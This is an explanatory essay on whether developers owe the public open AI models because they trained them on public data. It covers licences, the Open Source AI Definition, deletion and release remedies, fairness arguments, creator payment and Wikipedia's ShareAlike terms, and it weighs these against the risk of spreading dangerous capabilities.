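# Duties to open AI models trained on public data, and the risk of spreading dangerous capabilities

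## Model weights, open licences and three kinds of condition

A reciprocal openness obligation is a duty to open an AI model, wholly or partly, because its maker built it from material the public supplied. Supporters have looked for such a duty in the licences that already cover encyclopaedia articles and program code, and have proposed new laws and court orders to create one. Opponents answer that nobody can recall a model once copies are on the internet, and that releasing some models would give dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to people who could not otherwise get them. This danger is called proliferation risk. How much the two positions conflict depends on what the maker must release and on what terms.

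### From training data to weights

Today's large AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a general structure defined by program code and a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates training with a simple example in which a company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. The first guess, no better than random, might be that sales equal 2 times advertising plus 5,000. A training program compares the guess with past records, measures the average squared error, and changes the two numbers, say to 50 and 7,500, to reduce the error. The best values for two numbers can be calculated directly, but with billions of numbers, developers can only approach good values gradually, one batch of examples at a time.

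Language models are trained in the same way. Given the sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares the prediction with what Jane Austen wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The initial run for the larger version of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covered 5.5 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Training produces a set of files full of numbers, which are the weights. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the weights, not the code, contain the patterns from the data, so they are the part that developers are most likely to treat as proprietary and copyright owners are most likely to scrutinise.

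### Weights, data, code and hosted access

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The weights are enough for most practical purposes. One software developer wrote on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, the US non-profit that approves open-source licences, that retraining even a small model was far beyond their budget, and that for using, modifying or sharing a model the weights "are the form I need and want".

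Training data are more useful for understanding a model than for running one. Ai2 published the data behind Olmo 3 along with everything else, so researchers can trace the model's reasoning back to the documents it came from. Data can also show which authors' work went into a model. But turning a dataset into a working model is expensive. Training the larger Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, which covers following a known recipe but not trying new research ideas. Small models cost far less to train. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five of them, the smallest of which takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors.

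Training code shows how the developers filtered the text, which settings they chose and the order of the steps. With the code and a different dataset, a well-funded group can build a model of its own. Ai2 also released 1,707 checkpoints of the Olmicro models, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to find out when an ability emerges or to restart training from the middle. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that an outsider who has only the weights, only the code or only the data cannot rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the process the developer describes.

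With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and the user sends requests and receives answers. Hatta lists the drawbacks for the user: the provider can change the model, withdraw it, censor its output or keep a record of the user's work. People worried about misuse value this control because the provider can also refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Structured access builds on it by letting people use or study a model under supervision without holding its weights.

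Who gains a dangerous ability therefore depends largely on what a developer publishes. Anyone with the hardware to run the model can gain the ability from published weights, but only groups that can also pay for training can gain it from published data and code, unless the data are hazardous in themselves.

### Four senses of "public data"

"Publicly available" can mean simply that something is on the internet, and the U.S. Copyright Office warns that it is not a synonym for "authorized". Public data in this loose sense includes at least four kinds of material, which support quite different claims against a model maker.

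Some training data is in the public domain. *Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813 and has no copyright owner, so nobody can attach a condition to its use. An argument that a model trained on Austen belongs to everyone has to rest on fairness or on new legislation. Public-domain status varies by country. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum gave the example of the first Mickey Mouse, which is free to use in the United States but still under copyright in Germany because of an 1892 treaty.

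Other material is openly licensed. Much of Wikipedia's text carries a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone reuse an article but requires them to share adaptations on the same terms. In this case, identifiable people set a condition in advance. Of the four claims, theirs relies most on legal argument, and it depends on whether the model maker needed their permission.

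Some training data is publicly funded. The Pile, a dataset that several developers have used to train language models, includes PubMed Central, an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles run by the US National Institutes of Health. Many of the articles describe research that taxpayers paid for, so the public's claim is that of a funder who wants a return. A funder can require openness in its grant terms, but paying for research does not make it the copyright owner, and without such a term it has no licence to enforce.

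The largest share of web text, such as newspaper articles and blog posts, is open for anyone to read but has all rights reserved. Its authors may well want to be asked, paid or left out. Opening the model does none of these things, and publishing the training set would mean copying their work a second time. The Pile also included a more extreme case, Books3, which held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Those authors have a grievance, but it is hard to see how it supports giving the model away.

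The Pile contained Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Books3, so a model trained on it was "trained on public data" in several senses, and none of the four claims covers the whole dataset.

### How a licence works

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work. A licence is the author's permission for others to do some of these things, usually on conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and any further copying is infringement. But under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known licence for free software, a violator who stops regains the permission, and keeps it permanently if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days.

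A licence condition binds only people who need the licence's permission. If a court finds that training is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without consent, the developer did not need the licence and can ignore its terms. The EU's text-and-data-mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis, has a similar effect where the rightholder has not opted out. Even a developer who did infringe will ordinarily face damages or an order to stop, not an order to publish anything.

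Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright notice. A company can change the work and sell the result as a closed product. Many large open-weight models have roughly similar terms. More than 80 per cent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights carry fairly relaxed licences that allow modification and commercial use, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited in the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

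Share-alike licences, which programmers call copyleft, permit copying and modification but require anyone who distributes a derivative work to use the same terms. The GPL, first released in 1989, also requires them to supply the source code. Hatta describes a dispute over Chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Chardet was for years under the LGPL, a milder relative of the GPL, which required any company that distributed a modified version of the library to offer the changed source. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the new version under the MIT licence, which removed that requirement. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent. One analysis found less than 1.3 per cent structural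 overlap between the two versions, and the legal question remains open. Share-alike licences have always relied partly on compliance being easier than rewriting the code, which is no longer true for small libraries.

### The three kinds of condition

Debates about open models mix up three conditions that bind different people.

| Condition | Whom it binds | What it requires | Effect on access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
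| Reciprocal openness obligation | The maker of a model | Open the model, or parts of it, because of what went into it | Widens it |
| Share-alike term on a model | People who modify an open model and pass it on | Release their versions on the same terms | Keeps later versions open |
| Use restriction | Everyone who uses the model | Refrain from listed uses | Tries to narrow it |

*Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, gives an example of a reciprocal openness obligation based on the Open Database License. This licence covers OpenStreetMap's map data and relies on a special European right in databases. If a model counts as a database derived from its training data, the licence would require the maker to share the model on the same terms. If it counts only as a work produced from the database, as a printed map does, the maker would only have to do something like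 disclose which data went in. This approach avoids the need to prove that a model is a derivative work under copyright law, but inno3 concedes that it is limited because the database right exists only in Europe.

A maker who has voluntarily opened a model can use a share-alike term to keep improvements open too. In the GPL, the duty to share arises on distribution, so a company that altered a model under a similar term and offered it only as a hosted service would not have to share the altered weights. The Affero version of the GPL closes this gap for ordinary software by extending the duty to services that people use over a network.

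Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) impose use restrictions. They originated with the BLOOM language model and now cover tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face. They allow broad reuse but list forbidden uses, and a flow-down clause requires each recipient to impose the same list on anyone they pass the model to.

An openness obligation weakens the use restrictions intended as its safeguard, because it gives everyone access to the weights, including the people those restrictions are meant to stop. A user who breaks a restriction loses the legal permission to use the weights but still has a copy of them.

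### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

A duty to "open" a model needs a standard of openness, and the most prominent candidate is the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024. Version 1.0 was still the current one when the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 December 2026. It applies to any AI system whose users are free to use, study, modify and share it, for any purpose and without asking permission, and it makes three things a precondition for machine-learning systems:

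- **Parameters.** The weights and other configuration settings, on terms that the initiative approves.
- **Code.** The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data, under an approved open-source licence.
- **Data information.** Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes a full description of where the data came from and how the developers selected and labelled them, with a list of every public or purchasable source and where to get it.

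The words "for any purpose" exclude RAIL licences. They also exclude the caps on user numbers and commercial use that some developers impose, which the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) calls contradictory to the spirit of open source. The definition expressly allows share-alike terms. A law that measured openness by this definition would therefore forbid use restrictions on every model it opened. The definition also does not address whether copyright covers weights at all, which courts have yet to settle.

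An open-weight release meets one of the three requirements. Without the training code and the data information, outsiders can adapt the model but cannot trace a bias or fault to its source or reproduce the training. Few prominent developers release more than the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested the definition on earlier models, Olmo and Pythia were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence.

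Some critics think the definition is far too lenient. The security expert Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a standard letting developers withhold training data makes no sense, because for a neural network "the training data is the source code". The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft, objects that a substantially equivalent dataset is not the original one. The Open Source Initiative replies that practitioners do not necessarily need the data to modify a trained model, and that hospitals, for example, may train on patient records they can never publish. It does expect developers to share any data they legally can.

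The initiative has the stronger argument about what a law could demand. The EU exception permits copying for training but gives no right to put the copied works online, as the contributor who raised Mickey Mouse also explained on the Open Source Initiative's forum. A developer who trained lawfully on web pages that were publicly readable but not openly licensed could hand over the weights, the code and an exact account of which pages it used and when, but not the pages themselves. Only developers who had kept to public-domain and openly licensed text could lawfully meet a duty to publish the full dataset, and even they would have to check the law of each country where people can download it.

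## The proposal to make unlawfully trained models public, and the fairness argument

In December 2024 the British technology news site The Register published *Make illegally trained LLMs public domain as punishment*, an opinion article by the privacy campaigner Alexander Hanff about large language models (LLMs). Hanff had earlier demanded that OpenAI delete models he believed it had trained unlawfully on personal data. He now proposed that when developers break the law in gathering training data, their models should be put in the public domain as a penalty.

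Hanff argued that fines do not work because the largest technology companies count them as a cost of doing business. Deleting an unlawfully trained model would hurt them more, and would follow the logic of the American "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule, which stops prosecutors from using evidence that the police obtained illegally. But Hanff objected to deletion on environmental grounds, because training a large model takes an enormous amount of electricity and destroying the model would waste it. Making it public instead would end the developer's advantage while preserving the model. Hanff also thought the public had a fair claim to the model because their data had gone into it.

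In a 2023 article, which Wilf-Townsend (2025) cites in *The Deletion Remedy*, Jeremy Straub had already favored opening models and data to public use over destroying them.

### Do fines fail?

Some evidence supports Hanff. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, one of the commissioners, dissented, partly because Google kept a prediction algorithm that the unlawful data had made more valuable. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

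These payments were small compared with what the companies stood to gain, which is as much a reason for larger fines as for a new kind of penalty. Under disgorgement, an existing remedy in US law, a wrongdoer hands over the net profit attributable to the wrong, even if the victim lost much less. But it is hard to work out how much of a model's profit comes from one unlawful dataset among thousands of lawful ones.

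Developers sometimes offer to fix the model instead, by filtering its answers or by "unlearning", which means adjusting the weights to remove the influence of particular data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither undoes the original offence, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. In their view, the value of the copied works can persist in the weights, so a remedy that takes away the developer's gains may have to cover the model itself.

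### Deletion as the existing remedy

US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data to build tools for targeting advertisements. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, over claims that it had misled users about facial recognition. The company had also told people that their photos would be deleted if they closed their accounts, and then kept the photos. According to the FTC, Everalbum had to delete those photos and every facial recognition model it had developed from its users' pictures. Similar orders followed against Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that such orders strengthen deterrence, because companies that used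 to risk fairly small fines could now lose a vital business asset.

The orders typically cover any model derived "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and thinks it was reasonable for Everalbum, whose specialised model depended heavily on the photos. But a large language model may depend very little on any one source. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, and OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, so they would make up about 0.000009 per cent of the total. If using them had been unlawful, the rule would still require OpenAI to destroy the whole model, including its ability to write software and translate languages. The rule could therefore let someone with a very small claim threaten a company's most valuable property.

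Wilf-Townsend compares this with the law on buildings that cross a property line. If the intrusion is small, removing it would be expensive and the builder did not know about it, courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay for the land. He wants judges to ask similar questions about a model, including what the developer knew, how much the unlawful data contributed, what harm continues, and whether a milder order would be enough. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which extends the poisonous-tree doctrine to AI training, likewise proposes graduated remedies, including narrowly targeted injunctions. Unlearning might be another milder option. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes it as, in principle, cheaper and more precise than deletion, but the methods that Wilf-Townsend reviews remove information imperfectly and damage the model's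 performance.

The FTC now seems less interested in ordering deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador described such orders as among "the more extreme measures". On the same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid that required neither deletion nor payment. If the FTC is reluctant to order deletion, a remedy it pioneered, it is unlikely to order the release of models.

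### What a release order would do

Hanff's penalty needs an order to publish the model's files, because placing a model in the public domain does not give anyone a copy. Outsiders would gain almost nothing if the weights stayed on the developer's servers. If courts decide that copyright does not cover weights, every model's weights are already free of copyright, and developers protect them by keeping them secret.

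US copyright law offers little basis for ordering a model's release. A court may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of articles used to make unlawful copies, and *The New York Times* relies on that provision in asking for the destruction of OpenAI's models. "Other reasonable disposition" leaves room for something short of destruction, but publishing the articles would fit poorly with the aim of preventing copying. Federal courts are also supposed to limit injunctions to what the harm requires, and release would not remedy the plaintiff's harm. A legislature would almost certainly have to create the penalty.

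Releasing an unlawfully trained model could make things worse for the victims. Models memorise some of their training data, and Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim examples from ChatGPT. A developer can filter such passages out of a model's answers while the model stays on its servers, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the filter. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that weights may count as copies of a work if a machine can recover the work from them. If a judge accepted that argument, an order to release the weights would require the developer to distribute infringing copies worldwide. The release would also spread memorised personal data, which was Hanff's original grievance.

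Forced release would punish some developers more than others. The developer keeps the model and loses only its exclusive use. A company with its own data centres and millions of customers could go on selling access, while a start-up whose model was its main asset might fail. Lawsuits also take years, and developers replace their models much faster, so an order would often apply to a model the developer had already retired. The delay would make the release safer, since comparable open models might exist by then, but it would also weaken the deterrent.

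The most serious objection is that releasing a model could harm people who had no part in the case. A fine falls mainly on the company that broke the law, but releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, such as those that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, would also expose hospitals, banks and anyone else with vulnerable software. A statute could exempt dangerous models, but some of the most capable and profitable models would then escape the penalty, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue in court that their own products were too dangerous to publish.

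A developer that expected a deletion order could also publish its weights before the order came. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) observes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that did this. Wilf-Townsend notes that deletion achieves little once other people hold millions of copies, but that leniency would reward a defendant for making the damage worse.

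### Four arguments from fairness

Hanff claims that a model made from everyone's data should belong to everyone. If this claim is sound, it applies to lawfully trained models too. People who make this kind of claim draw on at least four arguments. Each uses a general principle and a factual claim to support the conclusion that the developer should open the model.

| Argument | Principle | Factual claim | Public data it needs |
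| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | Whoever profits from other people's unpaid contributions owes them a return | Developers profit from writing that the public supplied without payment | Openly licensed, or under copyright but readable online |
| Free-riding on a commons | Whoever draws on a shared resource should help to maintain it | Developers draw on volunteers' work and keep the product to themselves | Openly licensed |
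| Public funding | Taxpayers should not pay twice for the same thing | Taxes paid for the data, and the developer charges for the model | Publicly funded |
| Concentration of power | A few companies should not control a technology on which everyone depends | A few companies control the most capable models | None |

Data in the public domain gives little support to any of them. For example, Jane Austen can't receive anything in return for *Pride and Prejudice*, and nobody has to maintain the novel.

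### Reciprocity and the comparison with reading

Readers do not normally owe authors anything for what they learn. A novelist who spent years borrowing library books has no duty to share the royalties. Judge William Alsup took a similar view of the law in the Anthropic case in 2025. The headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) summarises his ruling as finding that training on copyrighted works was fair use, but building a library of pirated books "not so much". spinellis.gr's *Is it legal to use copyrighted works to train LLMs?* gives a reason: training distils the works into facts and ideas, which copyright deliberately leaves free for everyone. It also accepts that verbatim output is a real problem.

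The comparison with a library reader works well against an individual author who wants a reward for having influenced a model, but it is less convincing against a collective claim. One human reader gets through a few thousand books and competes with a handful of other writers. A developer copies a large part of all published text and sells a product that can compete with nearly everyone who wrote it. Neither the library example nor these numbers will settle the disagreement between people who think this difference in scale creates a new duty and people who think learning creates no duty at any scale.

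Even if developers owe contributors something in return, it does not follow that they owe them an open model, because the contributors differ too much for that to suit them all. A Wikipedia editor chose a licence that requires sharing, but a photographer who reserved all rights did not. Open weights may even leave the photographer worse off, because a free model that imitates commercial photographs can undercut the photographer more severely than an expensive one.

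A defender can reply that the debt is to the public as a whole, because no single contribution is large enough to repay. Wilf-Townsend makes a similar observation about lawsuits. The interests of one person who wrote a few online posts weigh little against a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the combined interests of everyone in that position might weigh a great deal. This is probably the best version of the reciprocity argument, but it no longer gives a reason to publish weights in particular. A tax on AI companies or a free hosted service would also repay the public, and neither would make a dangerous model impossible to withdraw.

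### What free-riding takes from a commons

An encyclopaedia article is still there after a developer copies it, unlike the grass on an overgrazed common pasture. The free-riding argument therefore needs evidence of some other loss, such as readers who ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site and so never become editors or donors. If that is happening, opening the model does not repair it, because an open chatbot can draw readers away just as a closed one can. Money, computing resources or a steady supply of corrections would help the site's volunteers more.

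The argument fits better where the commons consists of materials for building AI. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers create datasets, tests and fine-tuning methods in the belief that they are building shared infrastructure. Much of the value goes to large companies, including some that keep their own models closed. An open model would give these volunteers something similar in return, which they could study and build on. But many of them chose permissive licences, and someone who expressly permitted a use has a weak case for calling it unfair, unless they could not have foreseen what companies would do.

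Some legal rules do target free-riding. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that website terms, data licences and unfair competition law can all restrict large-scale copying, even where copyright law permits it. These rules help whoever assembled the data control it or demand payment. They would stop a developer from taking the data, but they give the wider public no claim to the model.

### Public money and the example of Apertus

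With the public-funding argument, it is at least clear who paid, but opening a whole model is a large return for funding part of its training data. The taxpayer-funded research in PubMed Central was only one of many sources in the Pile. Governments also rarely demand this sort of return. The United States built GPS with public money, and companies sell closed navigation products that rely on it without any duty to publish their maps. The argument is stronger for a model such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures and depends heavily on a public scientific database.

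The fairness argument is strongest when the public has paid for the model itself. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer, and published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They also released the training code, the intermediate checkpoints and the scripts for reconstructing the training data. The developers removed pages from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including pages collected before the request.

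The institutions that paid for Apertus decided to open it, so nobody had to prove that it was a derivative work or that its makers had broken the law. They also avoided some of the problems with reciprocity by respecting refusals and not assuming that everyone whose writing was online would welcome an open model. Other countries have supported models in related ways. Tan and colleagues mention Sweden's GPT-SW3, which its developers trained because ChatGPT performed poorly in Nordic languages, and BLOOM, which ran on a French public supercomputer.

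Public funding does not solve the problem of recall. The developers of Apertus ask users to download a new output filter every six months, so that the model stops repeating personal data that people have asked to have removed. Users who ignore the request keep a model without the filter. But a funder, unlike a court imposing a penalty, can decide before training begins what the model should be able to do and whether its abilities would make release unwise. A condition on public funding binds only developers who accept the funding, though these could include private developers that take a grant or time on a public supercomputer.

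### Concentration of power and "public AI"

The argument from concentration of power is a reason to want open models in general. It gives no special support to a duty that arises from public data, because it would apply equally to a model whose maker had paid for all of its training data. But many supporters of openness probably care more about concentration of power than about reciprocity, so the argument's main weakness matters.

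Tan and colleagues, who favour open models, argue that published weights by themselves are "inert". Running a large model for many users requires expensive processors and engineers to maintain the service. Making it useful takes further training, search tools and an interface, which companies usually keep private. They compare this to a free library so large that ordinary readers cannot find a book without hiring a guide, who can charge any price. On this view, a release order against a leading developer would mostly help other companies with data centres.

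Their remedy is "public AI". Governments would pay to run and adapt models as well as train them, and publicly accountable bodies, such as universities, national laboratories or utilities, would manage the service. One proposal is an "Airbus for AI", a joint venture of several countries modelled on the European aircraft maker. Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects have often been slow and wasteful, but point to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as successes. They also argue that regulating private companies is not enough, because regulation can restrain harmful conduct but does little to give people access.

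Their evidence is stronger on cost than on use. They report that in May 2025 people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, against 29,000 downloads for the similar-sized OLMo 2-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series from the non-profit Ai2. A shortage of computing power cannot explain this gap, because two models of about the same size need about the same hardware. The 6 million monthly downloads also suggest that small models, at least, are widely used. The claim holds best for the very large models that an individual cannot run at home.

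Those are also the models most likely to have dangerous abilities. A well-funded criminal group or a government can rent the processors needed to run them, but a village school cannot. If a developer published such a model and nobody provided public computing power, capable attackers could use it long before most of the people the release was meant to serve. Public hosting helps with access, and the Public AI Network, to which Tan belongs, offers Apertus through a hosted service. A public body could host a more dangerous model in the same way without publishing the weights, so that it could give people access, submit to democratic control and still refuse harmful requests. Tan and colleagues want both open models and public institutions, but most of their case against concentrated power depends on the institutions.

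### Payment instead of openness

Payment is a more natural return than a public model for authors who never wanted to give their work away. It also avoids proliferation risk, since the developer keeps the weights. Training a model probably takes millions of works, however, and Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* describes finding and paying all their owners as unrealistic. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* adds that large publishers and record companies would collect most of the money, as they already do, and pass little of it on.

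Wilf-Townsend suggests that a court could impose a mandatory licence, under which the developer pays each time the model produces something close enough to a protected work. The court could set the fee above the author's loss to discourage copying. It would have to decide what counts as close enough, and a passage 80 per cent identical to the original may or may not qualify, depending on which 20 per cent has changed. Many authors whose work improves a model would also receive nothing from a fee for each output, because their work never reappears in what the model produces.

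*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a platform like the photography sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, where customers can either buy a creator's picture or generate one with an AI system trained on the creators' pictures. The model has two creators, one better than the other. Customers' tastes lie along a line between the two creators' styles, and a picture is worth less to customers the further it is from their taste. The AI system can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for generated ones. A creator who cannot cover the cost of staying on the platform leaves and withdraws her pictures from training, which makes the AI system worse.

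An example with 1,000 customers shows what happens. Suppose that a perfectly matching picture from the weaker creator is worth 50 cents, one from the stronger creator 70 cents and a generated one 60 cents. A customer at one end of the line values the other end's pictures at a dollar less. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales, and staying on the platform costs the weaker one $20. The formulas in Luo and colleagues' paper then give these results:

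| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a creator's picture | 30 cents | 40 cents | 65 cents |
| Price of a generated picture | None sold | 60 cents | 60 cents |
| Weaker creator's sales | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 400 | 300 | 50 |
| Generated pictures sold | 0 | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $30 | $20 | $143 |
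| Stronger creator's income | $60 | $60 | $159 |
| Platform's income | $90 | $440 | $301 |

When the platform doesn't pay for training data, it keeps all 60 cents from a generated picture but only half of the 40 cents from a creator's. It would like to push more customers towards the AI system by charging more for creators' pictures, but the weaker creator earns exactly the $20 she needs and would leave with her training data if she earned less. When the platform has to share half the AI revenue with the creators, that money is enough to keep her, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of creators' pictures to 65 cents and she sells nothing, even though the AI system is no better or cheaper than before.

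Both creators are much richer supplying data than they were selling pictures. Customers lose almost all of what they had gained from low prices. The difference between what the pictures are worth to them and what they pay falls from $50 in total to about $1. Whether this is good for creators depends on whether they mainly want an income or an audience.

The result depends on the assumptions that a single platform sells both kinds of picture and sets both prices, that its AI system earns nothing without the creators' work, and that every contributor receives an equal share of the AI revenue. Luo and colleagues find that customers return to the creators if prompting the AI system takes enough effort. If contributors are instead paid according to how much their data improve the system, a displaced creator whose data add little may not earn enough to stay.

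Most importantly, a creator in this model can harm the platform by leaving. The author of a blog post can't do this to a language model's developer, because the model has already been trained on the post and one withdrawal would barely affect the next version. An unpaid blogger therefore lacks the protection that preserves the weaker creator's sales in the example, so payment would have less protection to undermine. Publishing the weights would make it impossible to withdraw from the published model. It would also reduce the revenue available to share with authors, since other companies could offer the same model without paying them.

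## Wikipedia and the ShareAlike licence

Wikipedia is a good test of whether an existing open licence can oblige a developer to open an AI model. Its volunteers publish their text under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA 4.0). The licence allows commercial use, but anyone who shares an article must credit the authors and keep the licence notice, and anyone who shares an adaptation must license it on the same terms.

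The ShareAlike duty applies only when someone produces "adapted material" and then shares it. The licence defines adapted material as copyrighted material that is based on the original and translates, alters or otherwise modifies it in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission. A Portuguese translation of an article qualifies, but the translator has no ShareAlike duty unless they share it.

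*Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) examines how ShareAlike terms apply under EU law at each stage of building and using an AI model. The two University of Amsterdam scholars found that ShareAlike will seldom apply to a trained model, mainly because of the licence's wording. They later published a version of the study as a journal article, *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences*.

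### One article, from download to answer

Suppose that a company in the EU trains a commercial language model on Wikipedia's article about the kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, and that nobody has reserved the article from automated analysis. Szkalej and Senftleben's reading of the law gives these results:

| Step | Does copyright cover it? | Does ShareAlike apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
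| Downloading the article | Yes, but an exception permits it | No |
| Cleaning it for a dataset | Probably, but the exception permits it | Only if the company shares the dataset |
| Training the model | Probably, but the exception permits it | No |
| Releasing the model | Only if protected parts of the article survive in the weights | Probably not |
| Answering a user | Only if the answer reproduces protected wording | Only to that answer, when someone shares it |

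EU law gives authors control over nearly every copy of their work, including a temporary one in a computer's memory that no human reads, so the download counts as a reproduction. But Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits it under an exception for text and data mining. Commercial developers can rely on the exception for any work they can lawfully access, and the directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

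The company then does not need the Creative Commons licence, which states that where a copyright exception covers a use, "You do not need to comply with its terms and conditions". This clause also applies to fair use, so whether a developer has any duties under the licence can vary by country. Even without an exception, downloading the article would not trigger ShareAlike, because the licence permits copying and imposes its conditions only on sharing.

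Next, the company strips out Wikipedia's formatting code, converts the article to plain text and perhaps adds labels. Each step may create another copy, which the mining exception also covers. The exception doesn't allow the company to publish the dataset, so it needs the licence to do that.

It is less clear which part of the licence would then apply. If the cleaned article is adapted material, the ShareAlike clause covers it directly. But under the licence, a "technical modification", such as a change of format, never produces adapted material. If the cleaning is only that, the company is sharing the original article, and it must still credit the authors, keep the licence notice and add no restrictions. Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that the article stays under ShareAlike terms either way.

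They also point out that if the publisher of a dataset ignored the licence, another developer who trained on it might lose the mining exception and infringe copyright. The exception covers only works that a developer can lawfully access. ShareAlike is probably strongest here, but it protects the text in the dataset and doesn't require anyone to open the model. A company that keeps its dataset private avoids the problem.

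### Training the model and releasing it

Lawyers disagree about whether training involves copying. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concluded on 3 November 2026 that it involves reproduction and that the mining exception generally covers it. As an Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar advises the EU's highest court, and his opinion was on *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and so is not reproduction, but that the exception would permit it in any case. On either view, the company in the example needs no licence.

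Szpunar's view of training is provisional. He advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. His opinion does not bind the judges, and judgment will follow later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

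A finished model is adapted material only if it contains protected parts of the article. A short passage may be enough, since the EU court has accepted that 11 words can be protected if they reflect the author's creative choices. Szkalej and Senftleben nevertheless assume that most models contain only unprotected numbers. They accept that models memorise some text, and that a judge might require the developer to prove that a model contains no protected passages, but they consider this too uncertain a basis for routinely enforcing ShareAlike. Courts in Germany and England have since reached different conclusions about whether models contain copies.

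Even if a court ruled that the weights contained part of the kakapo article, the company would not have to publish them. Under CC BY-SA, as under the GPL, a company that offers a model only as a hosted service isn't sharing it. Unlike the GPL, CC BY-SA doesn't require anyone to supply source code, so a company that did publish the weights could still withhold its training code and data. A campaigner who wants to open closed models would need a different licence as well as a favourable ruling.

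### What the model writes

The mining exception does not cover a model's output. This usually makes no difference. If a user asks what kakapos eat and the model answers in its own words, there is no infringement, because copyright does not protect facts. Szpunar draws a similar line for chatbots that retrieve news articles. They may report the facts, but can infringe the publisher's rights if they reuse its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

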